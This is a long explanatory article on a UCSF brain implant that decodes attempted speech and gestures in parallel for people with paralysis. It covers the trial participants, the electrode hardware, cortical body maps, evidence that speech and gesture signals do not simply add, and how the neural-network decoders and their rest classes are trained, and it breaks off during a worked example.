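# A brain implant that decodes speech and gestures at the same time

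## What the implant does and who has tried it

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device. Research teams have built BCIs that let people with paralysis move a cursor or a robotic arm, and others that turn attempts to speak into text or a synthetic voice. In September 2026, a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reported a system that decodes speech and gestures at the same time. A single implant on the surface of the brain detects attempts to say phrases and to make upper-body gestures, such as a wave. The team recorded from three people with paralysis, and two of them used the system to communicate through a full-body on-screen avatar.

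The study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* on September 14. Its first author is Samantha Brosler, a graduate student in bioengineering, and its corresponding author is Edward Chang, a professor of neurological surgery at UCSF. The US National Institutes of Health funded the work and announced it in a news release, *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026). The details of the study below come from that release and the press coverage, not the journal article, and some are missing.

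NIH calls the system the first to allow both kinds of communication at once. Brosler told the Financial Times that the wider aim is to move from interfaces that restore one function at a time to a single one that restores several ways of communicating and moving, according to RT en Español's *Revolucionario implante cerebral permite a personas con parálisis comunicar gestos* (2026). The repertoire is still small. One participant had ten gestures to choose from and the other had four, the same article reports, and *Новый мозговой имплантат восстанавливает одновременно и речь, и жесты при параличе* (2026), from the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, puts the number of phrases at ten. Within those limits, one participant reached 100 percent accuracy in conversational tests and the other did less well. Ten phrases are too few for open-ended conversation, and Chang presents the result as a proof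 of concept.

### Why the commands can outlast the movement

Saying a word takes coordinated movements of the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx, along with control of the breath. Many of the commands for those movements start in the motor cortex, on the brain's surface, and travel down into the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. They then pass to nerve cells whose fibers run out to the muscles. Commands for the arms and hands also go through the brainstem on their way to the spinal cord. Because the brainstem is narrow, a stroke there can block the commands for both speech and limb movement. The cortex keeps its blood supply, so the person may understand, remember and decide as before, and may still produce the command to say hello even though it can't reach the mouth.

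Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) causes similar paralysis by progressively killing the nerve cells that control movement, usually over a few years. Some of those cells are in the brainstem and spinal cord, but others are in the motor cortex, where the implant records. There is therefore somewhat less reason to expect intact movement commands in ALS than after a brainstem stroke. Thinking often remains clear, though a minority of people with ALS develop dementia.

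Researchers had to record from the cortex to find out whether it still produces usable commands after years of paralysis, and the evidence so far is encouraging. The Chang Lab's *Speech Neuroprosthesis*, a page for people considering joining the group's trial, describes how the team decoded full words from the brain of a participant who had been unable to speak for more than a decade. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, from another trial, describes a participant with ALS and severely impaired speech who operated a communication board and other devices through electrodes on the surface of the brain. Neither case guarantees that the next person's signals will be as good, and with ALS it is also unclear how long they will last.

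NIH names eye tracking as the current standard of care for people in this position. A camera follows the user's gaze as they select letters on an on-screen keyboard, and the computer reads the finished text aloud. Eye tracking needs no surgery and can work for someone who can move little besides their eyes, but it is slow and can be physically exhausting. Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Paralyzed People* also describes users having to spell one letter at a time. Other aids range from simple picture boards to text-to-speech programs, and NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) points out that they can have a limited vocabulary or depend on some remaining movement.

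Two of the three participants in the UCSF study had relied on head movement to communicate. One spent years tapping out letters with a pointer attached to a baseball cap, bending down to reach each one, according to Advisory Board (2021), which cites a New York Times report. The other selected letters with a commercial head tracker, at up to 14 words a minute, according to Metzger and colleagues (2023). Ordinary conversation is roughly ten times faster.

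These aids are slow, but a faster keyboard wouldn't fix their other problems. A person who types with their eyes has to look at the keyboard when they might want to look at the person they are talking to. They also can't shrug while they are still typing a sentence, or raise a hand to show that they haven't finished.

### From an attempted word to the screen

The UCSF implant sits on the sensorimotor cortex, a strip of the brain's surface that runs from near the top of the head down toward the ear, along both banks of a deep groove called the central sulcus. Each side of the brain has one of these strips. The tissue in front of the groove mostly sends movement commands, and the tissue behind it mostly receives touch and position signals from the body. From top to bottom, different stretches of the strip deal mainly with the legs, then the arm and hand, then the face, tongue and larynx.

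The borders are blurry, but this layout lets a single sheet of electrodes work for both speech and gesture if it is large enough and in the right place. Brosler gave a similar explanation in a comment quoted by 24 Канал, saying that the interface covers enough of the sensorimotor cortex to catch signals related to speech and body movements.

Most speech implant teams use one of two kinds of electrode. Chang's group uses electrocorticography (ECoG) arrays, thin sheets that rest on the surface of the brain, under the skull. *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS* describes them as silicone strips or grids that hold small metal disks. Hospitals use ECoG before epilepsy surgery to find where seizures start, often with the disks a centimeter apart. BCI researchers tend to space them a few millimeters apart to record brain activity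 in finer detail.

The alternative is the microelectrode array, a small grid of needles that a surgeon pushes into the cortex to record single neurons or small groups of them. According to *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech BCIs, these arrays give fast, fine-grained access to motor signals, but their main constraints are stability and calibration. ECoG offers a balance between coverage, timing and signal quality, according to the same review. Coverage probably matters most for a system that has to decode the mouth and the arm together. A typical needle grid is only a few millimeters across, so a team would need to implant several to sample widely separated areas.

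ECoG captures less detail in exchange, because a disk on the surface can't single out one neuron. It records the combined voltage of many thousands of cells, and much of that voltage changes slowly and is hard to tie to any particular movement. Researchers therefore often use high-gamma activity, which is the strength of fast electrical fluctuations at about 70 to 150 cycles a second. That strength tends to rise when the neurons under the electrode become more active, so researchers use it to measure local activity. The exact band varies between groups, and *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, for example, used 70 to 170 cycles a second.

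When a participant tries to say "hello," the brain areas for the larynx, tongue and lips become active in a particular order over perhaps a second, whether or not the muscles respond. The electrodes pick up the changing voltages, and a cable carries the signals out of the head to equipment that digitizes them. In a typical system, software then filters each electrode's signal to the high-gamma band and measures how strong the fluctuations are from moment to moment, relative to that electrode's usual level. With the 253 electrodes reported for this study, each moment yields 253 values, and the whole attempt produces a pattern of activity across the cortex over time.

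The decoder is the trained computer model that maps such a pattern to an intended word, phrase or movement. It learns from many examples. For each one, the participant sees a prompt and attempts the phrase, and the software stores the recording with the correct answer. After training, the model scores each option on its list against a new pattern and outputs the one with the highest score. A decoder that chooses from a fixed list of phrases in this way can't produce any others.

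In the new study, two decoders ran in parallel on the recorded activity, one for speech and one for gestures. Both are convolutional recurrent neural networks, according to *Мозговой имплантат помог воспроизвести речь и жесты парализованных людей* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), an article in the Russian science magazine N + 1. The convolutional part detects short, recurring shapes in the signal, such as a burst of activity over the tongue area. The recurrent part carries information forward in time, so the decoder can use the order of the bursts as well as their presence. The predicted phrase appeared as text at the bottom of the screen, and the avatar performed the predicted gesture.

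Each decoder also had a rest class, which it could output when the participant was not attempting the kind of action it decoded. The parallel design depends on this class. When someone says hello with still arms, the speech decoder should output "hello" and the gesture decoder should output "rest." If the gesture decoder could choose only gestures, the avatar would wave or shrug every time the participant spoke. With a rest class in both decoders, a person can speak, gesture, do both or do neither without first telling the system which.

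The participants actually tried to speak or move, and the decoders learned the brain activity that accompanies those attempts. NIH wrote that the BCI translated participants' "thoughts" into commands, and some of the press coverage uses the same word, but it describes the system only loosely. Wondering whether to wave is different from attempting to wave, though how well a decoder separates the two needs to be tested. A system that could read out whatever someone is thinking would be different and much harder to build.

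### The participants

24 Канал's article calls the three people Bravo-1r, Bravo-3 and Bravo-6. It draws on *Un implante cerebral permite a personas con parálisis hablar y gesticular* (2026), a report in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador. The code names come from BRAVO (Brain-Computer Interface Restoration of Arm and Voice), a clinical trial at UCSF that began in November 2018. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, an earlier paper from the trial, lists two goals for it: to record how often the implant causes adverse events, and to find out whether ECoG with custom decoders can support long-term technology that restores communication and mobility. The US Food and Drug Administration granted the implant an investigational device exemption, which permits its use in research but not its general sale.

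Bravo-1r, almost certainly the man whom earlier papers call Bravo-1 and the press calls Pancho, had a brainstem stroke at age 20. According to Advisory Board, he had gone home the day before, able to walk and talk, after surgery for severe stomach injuries. A blood clot from the operation apparently caused the stroke. He fell into a coma, and when he woke a week later he could no longer speak. His limbs are also severely paralyzed, though he kept enough control of his head to use the baseball-cap pointer.

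He has done more in the trial than anyone else in the new study. With his first implant, the UCSF team turned his attempts to say words into text on a screen, using a vocabulary of 50 words. The team later had him spell words with NATO code words (Alpha, Bravo, Charlie), which raised the vocabulary to more than 1,100, according to UCSF Health's *First “Neuroprosthesis” Expands Vocabulary and Mobility for Man With Paralysis*. He also used the interface to move a robotic arm and handle objects. He therefore came to the gesture study with years of practice at attempting speech and movement on cue.

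Bravo-3 is a woman called Ann in UCSF's *How Artificial Intelligence Gave Paralyzed Woman Her Voice Back* (2023). She had a stroke in 2005 and has described her condition as locked-in syndrome, in which a person is awake and aware but can hardly move. Metzger and colleagues report that she has anarthria, which means she cannot articulate speech, and that her arms and hands are too weak to type. In their 2023 study she controlled a talking digital face, the direct forerunner of the full-body avatar. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review of the field, identifies her as Bravo-3 and lists her again as the only participant in a 2025 study.

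Bravo-6 has ALS. The coverage includes little else about this person and nothing about any earlier part in the trial. 24 Канал reports that Bravo-6 only imagined the gestures, without moving. But NIH describes the participants as attempting gestures, so Bravo-6 probably tried to move and no movement followed.

If so, Bravo-6's results could help show whether the decoder relies on the brain's command to move or on feedback from the movement. NIH describes the participants' paralysis as varying in degree, so some of them may have moved a little when they tried to gesture. A moving arm sends touch and position signals back to the sensorimotor cortex. The array would record those signals along with the command, and a decoder could come to rely partly on them. When nothing moves, there is much less feedback, so successful decoding is stronger evidence that the decoder uses the command itself.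 The evidence here is one person and a secondhand press report, so it only justifies a close look at Bravo-6's results.

NIH did not name the two participants who used the avatar, so it is hard to tell from the public accounts whether the participant with the better score had long experience of the trial, or had a stroke rather than ALS.

The three are also a selected group. The Chang Lab looks for adults with little or no speech and limited upper-body movement who live within a two-hour drive of UCSF. Qualifying causes of paralysis include stroke, ALS, multiple sclerosis and spinal cord injury. The registry entry, Veeva's *ECoG BMI for Motor and Speech Control*, lists exclusions including a history of seizures, a weakened immune system and an implanted electronic device such as a pacemaker. It describes a feasibility study with no comparison group.

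Participants have one operation to place the implant and another to remove it. Between the two, they take part in recording sessions, sometimes at home, for up to five years. They can withdraw at any time. The lab pays them $50 a session, up to $5,000 a year, and tells candidates that the study is not intended to benefit them directly.

### The array and the cable

Vazquez (2026) reports in *Crean un implante cerebral que permite a personas con parálisis comunicar palabras* that all three participants had an ECoG array over the sensorimotor cortex. Only 24 Канал reports that surgeons placed 253 electrodes on the patients' left hemisphere. The left hemisphere is a sensible choice for decoding both speech and gestures because it mainly controls the right arm and hand and, in most people, is dominant for language.

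*Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, an earlier study with Bravo-1 and Bravo-3, describes both of their arrays, so the figure can be checked for two of the three participants. Bravo-3 received hers in September 2022. It has 253 electrodes spaced 3 millimeters apart over the left hemisphere, which matches the press account. Bravo-1 received his in February 2019, before the newer hardware was available, and it had 128 electrodes spaced 4 millimeters apart.

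The two designs cover a similar area of brain. If the electrodes form a square grid, 128 of them spaced 4 millimeters apart cover about 20 square centimeters, and 253 spaced 3 millimeters apart cover about 23. (The Chang Lab compares the whole device to a credit card, which is about twice that size.) The newer array mostly adds density, with nearly twice as many measurements. The surgeons also placed it differently. Bravo-1's array covered part of the frontal cortex and the tissue on either side of the central sulcus. Bravo-3's sits further back, centered on the sulcus, and reaches into the temporal cortex. The team chose that position to capture speech movements better. They had not yet reported the combined speech-and-gesture system, so any benefit for decoding gestures may have been partly luck.

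The evidence that all three participants had the same array in the new study is well documented for Bravo-3, but for Bravo-6 it comes only from the press account. The count of 253 electrodes for Bravo-1r can't refer to the implant he received in 2019, so the "r" may stand for "reimplanted," though neither the press reports nor the NIH release explains the letter. Bravo-1 had carried his first array for 1,752 days when the team collected results in the winter of 2023–2024. The trial's rules call for removal after five years, which for him would have been in February 2024.

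Reimplantation is still the best guess, but the trial's registry entry excludes anyone who has had earlier surgery inside the skull, so a second implant would presumably have needed an exception. The press account could also be wrong that all the patients had the same number of electrodes. If the guess is right, a person can give up one array, receive another and return to decoding, which would matter to anyone who hoped to use such an implant for decades.

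The implant in the new study is wired. NIH describes a system that connects the implanted sensors to external processing units. According to the earlier paper on Bravo-1 and Bravo-3, their implants connect through a skull-mounted connector that passes through the skin. During a session, the team attaches a headstage, an external unit that digitizes the signals and sends them to a computer for decoding. Because the decoder runs outside the body, the researchers can retrain or replace it without another operation, but the participant can communicate this way only while attached to the equipment. Chang's group plans to test a fully implanted wireless version soon.

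## Recordings of the brain during speech and gestures

### The body map

The idea that the arm and the mouth have separate zones on the cortex comes largely from Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon who briefly stimulated points across the brain's surface in awake patients and noted how the body responded. His results became the motor homunculus, a famous cartoon of a distorted human figure stretched along the motor cortex. Penfield noticed that the functions of some regions overlapped, according to López Lloreda (2026), in *Single-neuron recordings zoom into ‘blurry map’ of human motor cortex*, but the cartoon barely shows this.

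Later methods mostly supported the idea of an orderly body map. *Hand Knob Area of Premotor Cortex Represents the Whole Body* (Willett, Deo and colleagues, 2020) summarizes brain scans and ECoG recordings of high-gamma activity that show largely separate areas for the face, arm and leg, with occasional exceptions. These areas run along the precentral gyrus, the ridge just in front of the central sulcus. *The speech neuroprosthesis* (Silva, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2024), a review from Chang's group, places the hand area directly above the area that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx.

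But brain scans and ECoG average over very large numbers of cells. If the map were strict even at the level of single neurons, those in the hand area would not change their activity when a person talked. Stavisky, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, tested this in two people, T5 and T8, whose arms and legs were paralyzed by spinal cord injuries but who could still speak. Each already had two 96-electrode microelectrode arrays in the "hand knob," the part of the precentral gyrus most associated with the hand, implanted for BrainGate2, a clinical trial of BCIs. The participants heard one of ten syllables or ten short words and repeated it after a cue.

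The neurons' firing rates (electrical pulses per second) changed for at least one syllable at 73 of 104 electrodes in T5 and 47 of 101 in T8. In an offline test, a decoder correctly identified the spoken syllable 85 percent of the time for T5 and 55 percent for T8. Guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. Activity was two to seven times stronger during speaking than just after the prompt, so hearing the word can't explain most of it. Of the 120 electrodes that responded to syllables, 99 also responded to at least one other movement of the mouth or face, which suggests that the activity has more to do with controlling muscles than with language. Attempted arm movements still produced changes in firing rate nearly three times as large.

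Willett and colleagues extended the test to the rest of the body. T5 took part again, along with T7, who had ALS and could still move, though weakness limited some arm movements. T5 made or attempted 32 different movements on cue, and all of them changed the firing in the hand area. In both people, arm movements had the largest effect. The effect of face movements was 38 percent as large, and that of leg movements was more than half as large. The researchers also checked whether neurons for different body parts were grouped in different places within the arrays, and saw no clear pattern.

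Both studies sampled only the hand knob. *A mosaic of whole-body representations on the human precentral gyrus* (Deo, Okorokova and colleagues, June 2026) combined recordings from 20 arrays in eight people with paralysis, spread along much of the ridge. It found the entire body represented at every place sampled. For example, the arm region carries some information about the face, and the face region carries some about the legs (Stanford University, 2026). The relative strength of the different body parts still roughly followed the homunculus, the old map. Two areas responded preferentially to speech, and an area between them responded mainly to the mouth and face. In *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, a man with ALS moved a cursor using electrodes in speech cortex.

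For a surface implant like UCSF's, this probably means a disk over the hand area records a large arm signal and a much smaller speech signal. *Microscale organization and separability of upper extremity representations* (2026) describes recordings from the brain surface of 11 patients during awake surgery, with 1,024 contacts spaced 0.4 millimeters apart. Hand shapes from rock, paper, scissors produced consistent, local patterns of high-gamma activity. Movements of different arm and hand joints activated overlapping regions, which were larger for joints nearer the trunk. The amount of overlap was related to how well a decoder could tell the movements apart. UCSF's electrodes are 3 millimeters apart, so they will miss some of that detail. A shrug, which uses the shoulder, may be easier to detect than to distinguish from other arm movements.

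The cortex holds detailed information about hand gestures. In *Gesture encoding in human left precentral gyrus neuronal ensembles*, two people with spinal cord injuries attempted 48 different gestures, and decoders identified the gesture about 70 percent of the time, or about 90 percent for sets of ten. The recordings came from needle electrodes inserted into the cortex, so they don't show how much of this information an ECoG array can pick up.

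It is still unclear why activity in the hand area carries information about speech. Stavisky and colleagues mention two proposals from earlier work: that the hand and mouth need to coordinate, and that speech and hand gestures share an evolutionary history. But the recordings don't establish that the hand area helps anyone talk. Tamar Makin, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, says in López Lloreda's article that information a decoder can extract from a brain area may not matter to the behavior. A decoder could, for example, use a weak speech signal in the hand area that the brain doesn't use to produce speech.

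### What it would mean for the signals to add up

Even if one electrode responds both to "hello" and to a wave, activity at the other 252 may still distinguish the two. The harder problem is how that electrode responds when the person does both at once. The simplest possibility, called the additive hypothesis, is that the activity in a concurrent trial equals the speech activity plus the gesture activity. According to NIH, scientists had suspected this.

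It would be convenient for engineers if the brain signals for speech and gestures added when a person did both. Ten phrases and ten gestures make 100 possible pairings, but a team could record the 20 actions separately and calculate the expected signal for each pairing. If the signals don't add, the team needs recordings of people doing both at once, perhaps for many different pairings.

The test takes three sets of recordings: someone attempting a phrase, the same person attempting a gesture, and the same person attempting both. For each electrode, at each moment, the researcher calculates

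residual = both − (speech + gesture)

where each term is the average change from that electrode's resting level. Using changes matters, since adding the raw levels would count the resting activity twice. Suppose an electrode rests at 10 units, rises to 14 during "hello" and rises to 13 during a wave. The changes are 4 and 3, so the additive hypothesis predicts a rise of 7, to 17. If the electrode reaches only 15 when the person does both, the residual is −2.

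Random noise will keep the residual from being exactly zero, so the researcher needs enough trials to show that it is larger than chance would produce. Timing and the scale of measurement can also create a residual even when the brain's signals do add. People may start waving a little later when they are also speaking, and then the averages no longer line up. High-gamma power from two independent sources roughly adds, but many analyses use the logarithm of power, which does not add in the same way.

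If a residual survives those checks, it could still come from several places:

- **Saturation.** Neurons can fire only so fast. If speech and gesture each push a site close to its limit, doing both can't push it twice as far. The shortfall should then be largest where both actions produce strong activity, and close to zero at sites that respond to only one of them.
- **Competition.** One action may suppress the signals of the other. In the extreme case the brain produces only the gesture pattern, and the residual looks like the speech pattern with its sign reversed. Unlike saturation, this could weaken speech activity at a site that hardly responds to gestures.
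- **Divided attention.** Doing two things at once is harder, and the signals for one or both may become weaker or less consistent. A second task with no movement in it, such as counting tones, should then have a similar effect.
- **Less effort.** A participant may try less hard at each action when attempting both. This is difficult to rule out in someone whose muscles barely respond, because no visible movement shows how hard they tried.

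All four would usually make the combined activity smaller than the sum. A positive residual would need another explanation, such as extra activity for coordinating the two actions. Two findings make such activity plausible. Stimulating part of the motor cortex in other primates can produce complex, goal-directed movements of several body parts, according to *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*. In people, Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023), in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, describe a network whose regions alternate with the zones for particular body parts. An array that stretched from the mouth area to the hand area could well cover part of this network.

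Willett and colleagues also found a "compositional" code, in which the activity for one movement is the sum of a part that stands for the limb and a part that stands for the type of movement. Closing the hand and curling the toes, for example, share the second part. The code is easy to confuse with this hypothesis because both involve addition, but it describes single movements and does not predict the activity when a person attempts two movements together.

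*Brain control of bimanual movement enabled by recurrent neural networks* reports that activity in T5's hand area was nonlinear when he attempted to move both hands, so the two-handed pattern was not just the sum of the two one-handed patterns. Two hands have more in common than a hand and a tongue do, so this result is only a loose guide to speech and gesture.

### Talking while moving a cursor

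NIH's news release says that attempting speech and gestures at once "seemingly diminishes speech capabilities," and links to Stavisky, Willett and colleagues (2020), *Speech-related dorsal motor cortex activity does not interfere with iBCI cursor control*. (An iBCI is a BCI with electrodes inside the cortex.) As its title suggests, the paper mainly examined whether talking would disrupt a BCI that decodes arm movements, which is the reverse of the effect NIH describes. If the hand area responds to speech, a person who talked while using a robotic arm might move it by accident.

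The only participant, T5, was 65 and had had his arrays for 28 months. He moved a cursor to targets on a screen by attempting to push a joystick with his right hand. Every few seconds he heard a pair of clicks. In some blocks of trials he responded with a short word, such as "seal" or "bat," and in others he stayed silent. The silent blocks separated the effect of speaking from the distraction of hearing the clicks. He also had to keep his head still, because the hand area is also active during head movements and that activity might have affected the decoder. On the same days, he also spoke the words without using the cursor.

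When T5 only spoke, the firing rates in his hand area changed by an average of 6.40 pulses a second per electrode. When he spoke while moving the cursor, speaking changed them by only 1.85. Under the additive hypothesis, the two figures would be the same, so the residual is roughly 4.5 pulses a second or more, about 70 percent of the speech signal when he only spoke. There was therefore already good evidence against simple addition in 2020, at least in one man's hand area.

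Speaking had a small effect on the cursor, pushing it with about 8 percent of the strength of a deliberate movement. T5 reached targets slightly faster in the speaking blocks (a median of 1.77 seconds) than in the silent ones (1.86 seconds). The researchers suggest that holding back a response to the clicks may itself have been distracting. Trials with clicks were slower than trials without them, whether or not he spoke.

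T5 did slow down in a final block, when he told a story of his own while moving the cursor. His median time rose to 3.35 seconds, from 2.73 in the preceding silent block. The team attributed this to the mental effort of making up a story, and T5 reported that he sometimes had to stop thinking about the story to hit a target. But the researchers acknowledged that continuous speech might also interfere with the decoder more directly than single words do. One block isn't enough to separate the two explanations, which matters because conversation is much more like storytelling than like saying single words on cue.

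T5 could talk normally, and the experiment didn't test whether his speech became slower, less clear or less accurate when he used the cursor. It measured a drop in speech-related activity in the hand area. The paper comes closest to NIH's summary in its discussion, which warns that the hand area alone would be a poor source for decoding speech and arm movements together, because this activity fades during arm movements. Stavisky and colleagues recommend also recording from the speech areas lower down, as the UCSF array does. They did not record there, so their results don't show whether the main speech signal also weakens when someone gestures.

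Competition seems the most likely of the four explanations for what happened in T5's hand area. The paper cites earlier evidence that the arm opposite the recorded side of the brain dominates there, suppressing activity for the head, the legs and the other arm when a person tries to move them at the same time. The paper doesn't establish why this happens. The hand area might receive a coordination signal from the speech areas and block it when the arm is in use. It might contribute to speech only when it isn't otherwise active. Or T5's brain might have learned, over many months with a BCI, to suppress activity that disturbed the cursor. The paper suggests testing the last idea in someone new to BCIs, with no cursor on the screen to provide feedback.

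The experiment also suggests that speech could interfere with any system that decodes gestures while people talk. Speech activity in the hand area was strongest when T5 wasn't trying to move his arm. If the cursor decoder had been running then, speaking would have pushed the cursor with about 30 percent of the strength of a deliberate movement. An avatar might therefore be most likely to make an unintended gesture when its user is talking without trying to move. The rest class in UCSF's gesture decoder has to handle this case.

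### What the UCSF team found

The UCSF team recorded all three participants as they attempted phrases and gestures, separately and together. Кузнецова–Фантони reports that the implant picked up signals for the upper limbs, mouth and face, as the classical map would predict.

According to NIH, brain activity in the concurrent trials partly overlapped with activity in the isolated trials, but it looked very different from either kind and was not simply the two combined. Both can be true if some of the same sites respond in all three conditions but the strength of their responses changes in the concurrent one.

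Testing the additive hypothesis requires comparing the combined activity with the sum of the activity for speech alone and for gestures alone. A difference from each of the two would not be enough to reject the hypothesis, since a perfect sum would also differ from each of its parts. NIH reports the outcome of the comparison with the sum but gives neither the size nor the sign of the residual. In its release, NIH calls multimodal communication "more than the sum of its parts," but this is a figure of speech, and the combined activity may well have been smaller than the sum, as it was in T5's hand area.

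It would also help to know where the residual was. If it was mostly in the hand area, the finding would extend the 2020 result to a different kind of electrode and a task closer to conversation. A large residual in the speech area would be new, and more worrying for a speech decoder, because gesturing would then be altering the signals the decoder depends on most. NIH reports that decoders trained on concurrent trials did better on concurrent speech and gestures, which fits with a change in the signals but doesn't show where the change was or what caused it.

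Separately trained speech and gesture decoders may interfere with each other when they run in parallel, because the brain areas for speech and upper-limb movement partly overlap, according to *单个脑机接口装置同步解码言语与手势*, a Chinese newspaper report on the study (Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

### From three people with paralysis to other brains

The recordings are good evidence that these three brains still produced distinguishable commands for speech and gestures. They are also reasonable evidence that the additive hypothesis is not a general rule, since a few clear exceptions are enough to disprove one. A larger group would be needed to establish how often the hypothesis fails and by how much.

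The results may not apply to people without paralysis, because long disuse could change the motor cortex. Some earlier studies reported such changes, but *Motor somatotopy impacts imagery strategy success in human intracortical brain–computer interfaces* cites a number of studies of people with chronic paralysis or amputations that suggest reorganization is limited. The June 2026 map also offers some reassurance. Four of its eight participants had spinal cord injuries, three had ALS and one had had a stroke, and López Lloreda quotes the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano as finding the consistency across these conditions convincing. In the same article, however, Deo says it is still unclear whether the findings apply to the general population. Much of the earlier evidence also comes from one participant, T5, who took part in the studies of speech, whole-body movement, two-handed movement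 and talking with a cursor.

The residual is probably more vulnerable to this problem than the map is. A healthy person waves without thinking, but someone who hasn't moved an arm for 20 years may have to concentrate on the attempt. Concentrating on two attempts at once could weaken both, so that person's residual might partly reflect effort and attention. Someone who can move also gets more feedback from the arm, which could change both the sum and the concurrent activity. The gestures in the study were also prompted from a short list, whereas people normally gesture spontaneously and time the movement to their words.

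A better test would be to study people who have ECoG electrodes in place before epilepsy surgery, many of whom can talk and move normally. If they spoke, gestured and did both on the same cues, researchers could calculate the same residual and use video and muscle recordings to check the timing and effort of each movement. A similar residual in that group would suggest that the interaction is a normal part of how the brain controls speech and gesture. If it were much smaller, paralysis or the strain of attempting both would be a more likely cause. The answer matters less for the design of the implant, since its users will have paralysis and a decoder has to work with the signals they produce.

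## Experiments on training the decoders

The UCSF team's choice of training data mattered because the signals for speech and gestures don't simply add together. The public accounts suggest that including concurrent trials helped in two ways, but they give no figures for the improvement.

### From voltages to probabilities

Кузнецова–Фантони names the type of decoder but gives little further detail. The lab's earlier work is much better documented. In *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*, Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues (2023) describe each step of the system that Bravo-3 used to control the talking face. The steps and figures here are from that system, and the new one may differ.

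Software first subtracts the average signal across all the electrodes from each electrode's signal to remove shared electrical noise. It then measures high-gamma activity 200 times a second. The 2023 decoders also used the slow part of the signal, below about 17 cycles a second, so each of the 253 electrodes supplied two values, for a total of 506 at each moment.

Some electrodes have stronger signals than others, and the strength can drift. To correct for this, the software rescales each value against the same electrode's last 30 seconds:

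z = (value − average) / standard deviation

If an electrode's readings average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 10 gets a score of 0 and a reading of 14 gets a score of 2. In conversation, attempting to speak for most of half a minute raises the average, so the decoder may receive lower scores for later speech than it did at the start.

Next, the software cuts the signal into time windows. For whole sentences, the team used eight-second windows. During training, they shifted each window at random by up to a second so that the decoder couldn't rely on every attempt starting at the same moment. For single words and hand movements, they used four-second windows. The ten phrases in the new study are probably short enough for a window closer to four seconds.

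The convolutional layer then detects short patterns within the window. By this point the software has reduced the signal to about 33 measurements a second. The layer has 500 kernels, each a set of learned weights covering all 506 values across four consecutive measurements, or 120 milliseconds. For each kernel, the layer multiplies the values by the weights and adds the results. The total is high when the signal resembles the kernel's pattern, which might be activity rising over the tongue area while it falls over the lip area. The layer then repeats the calculation on the next 120 milliseconds.

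The recurrent layers track the order of these patterns by keeping a running summary of the window as a few hundred numbers. At each step they combine the old summary with the latest kernel scores, using learned weights to control how much of the old summary they keep. The 2023 decoder had four such layers, which ran through the window both forward and backward. The backward pass lets the decoder use the end of a word to help identify its beginning, but the decoder has to wait for the end.

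The last layer gives each option a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of option *i* = e^(score of *i*) / sum of e^(score) over all options

If three options score 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. In training, the software compares these probabilities with the correct answer and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. It repeats this over many examples.

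In 2023, the decoder's options for sentences were 39 speech sounds, silence and a technical "blank," and a language model then assembled the sounds into words. For a list of ten phrases, a decoder can instead assign a probability to each whole phrase, which is simpler and needs less data.

### Two decoders and a rest class

The 2023 study also included a small test of speech and hand movements with the same array. Bravo-3 attempted one of 26 code words or one of four finger movements, and a single classifier (a decoder that picks from a fixed list) chose among all 30. It correctly distinguished speech from finger movements in 569 of 570 test trials. Metzger and colleagues found that the activity patterns across the electrodes for finger movements were largely independent of those for code words.

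This was good evidence that one array could support both, but every trial contained exactly one action. The 30 probabilities had to add up to 1, so a finger movement could become more probable only if the other options became less so. The classifier couldn't indicate that she had attempted both a word and a movement, or neither.

A single classifier could decode a phrase and a gesture together if its options included every combination. With ten phrases, ten gestures and the option to do nothing in either channel, that makes 11 × 11 = 121 options, and the classifier would need training examples of each. Two parallel decoders need only 11 options each. One can also fail without the other, so the avatar can still make the right gesture when the phrase is wrong.

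Decoding speech and gestures at the same time requires two labels for every training trial, one for each decoder. For the gesture decoder, "rest" means only that there is no gesture, and the brain may still be busy with something else. If the team labeled only moments of quiet brain activity as rest, the gesture decoder could learn to detect brain activity in general rather than gestures, and would then produce false activations whenever the user spoke.

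A good set of rest examples would include speech, the most obvious case, as well as coughing, swallowing and attempts to shift in a chair. It would also include listening to someone else talk, because sensorimotor cortex can respond to that too.

Other systems detect whether someone is attempting anything separately from identifying what they are attempting. The lab's 2022 spelling system, described in *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, had one model to detect speech and another to classify it. *Multi-gesture drag-and-drop decoding in a 2D iBCI control task* (2025) describes a "latch decoder," designed for actions such as holding down a mouse button. One part identifies the hand gesture while another, running in parallel, detects only whether the person is attempting one. The study tested decoding in two people who attempted gestures lasting one, two or four seconds.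 Using a rest class is simpler because one model makes both decisions, but that model then has to be good at both.

Detecting silence was easier in the 2023 sentence decoder because a cue told Bravo-3 when to start, so the decoder only had to detect when she had finished. Starting 1.9 seconds after the cue, the software checked every 0.8 seconds and ended the trial if the average probability of silence over roughly the last second was above 88.8 percent. A mistake could cut a sentence short or delay it. In a system that runs continuously, a mistake in the rest class can make the avatar wave when the user didn't intend it to. If a gesture decoder makes one decision a second and wrongly detects a gesture in just 1 percent of them, it produces 36 false activations an hour.

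### An example with one electrode

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the training data affect these errors. Suppose that one electrode responds to both speech and gestures. It reads 0 at rest, 4 during a gesture, 3 during speech and 4.5 when the person attempts both. Under the additive hypothesis, the last reading would be 7. A simple gesture decoder reports a gesture whenever the reading is above a threshold.

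If the team trains the gesture decoder only on rest, which gives a reading of 0, and on gestures alone, which give a reading of 4, the natural threshold is halfway between them, at 2. Speech gives a reading of 3, so the decoder reports a gesture every time the person speaks.

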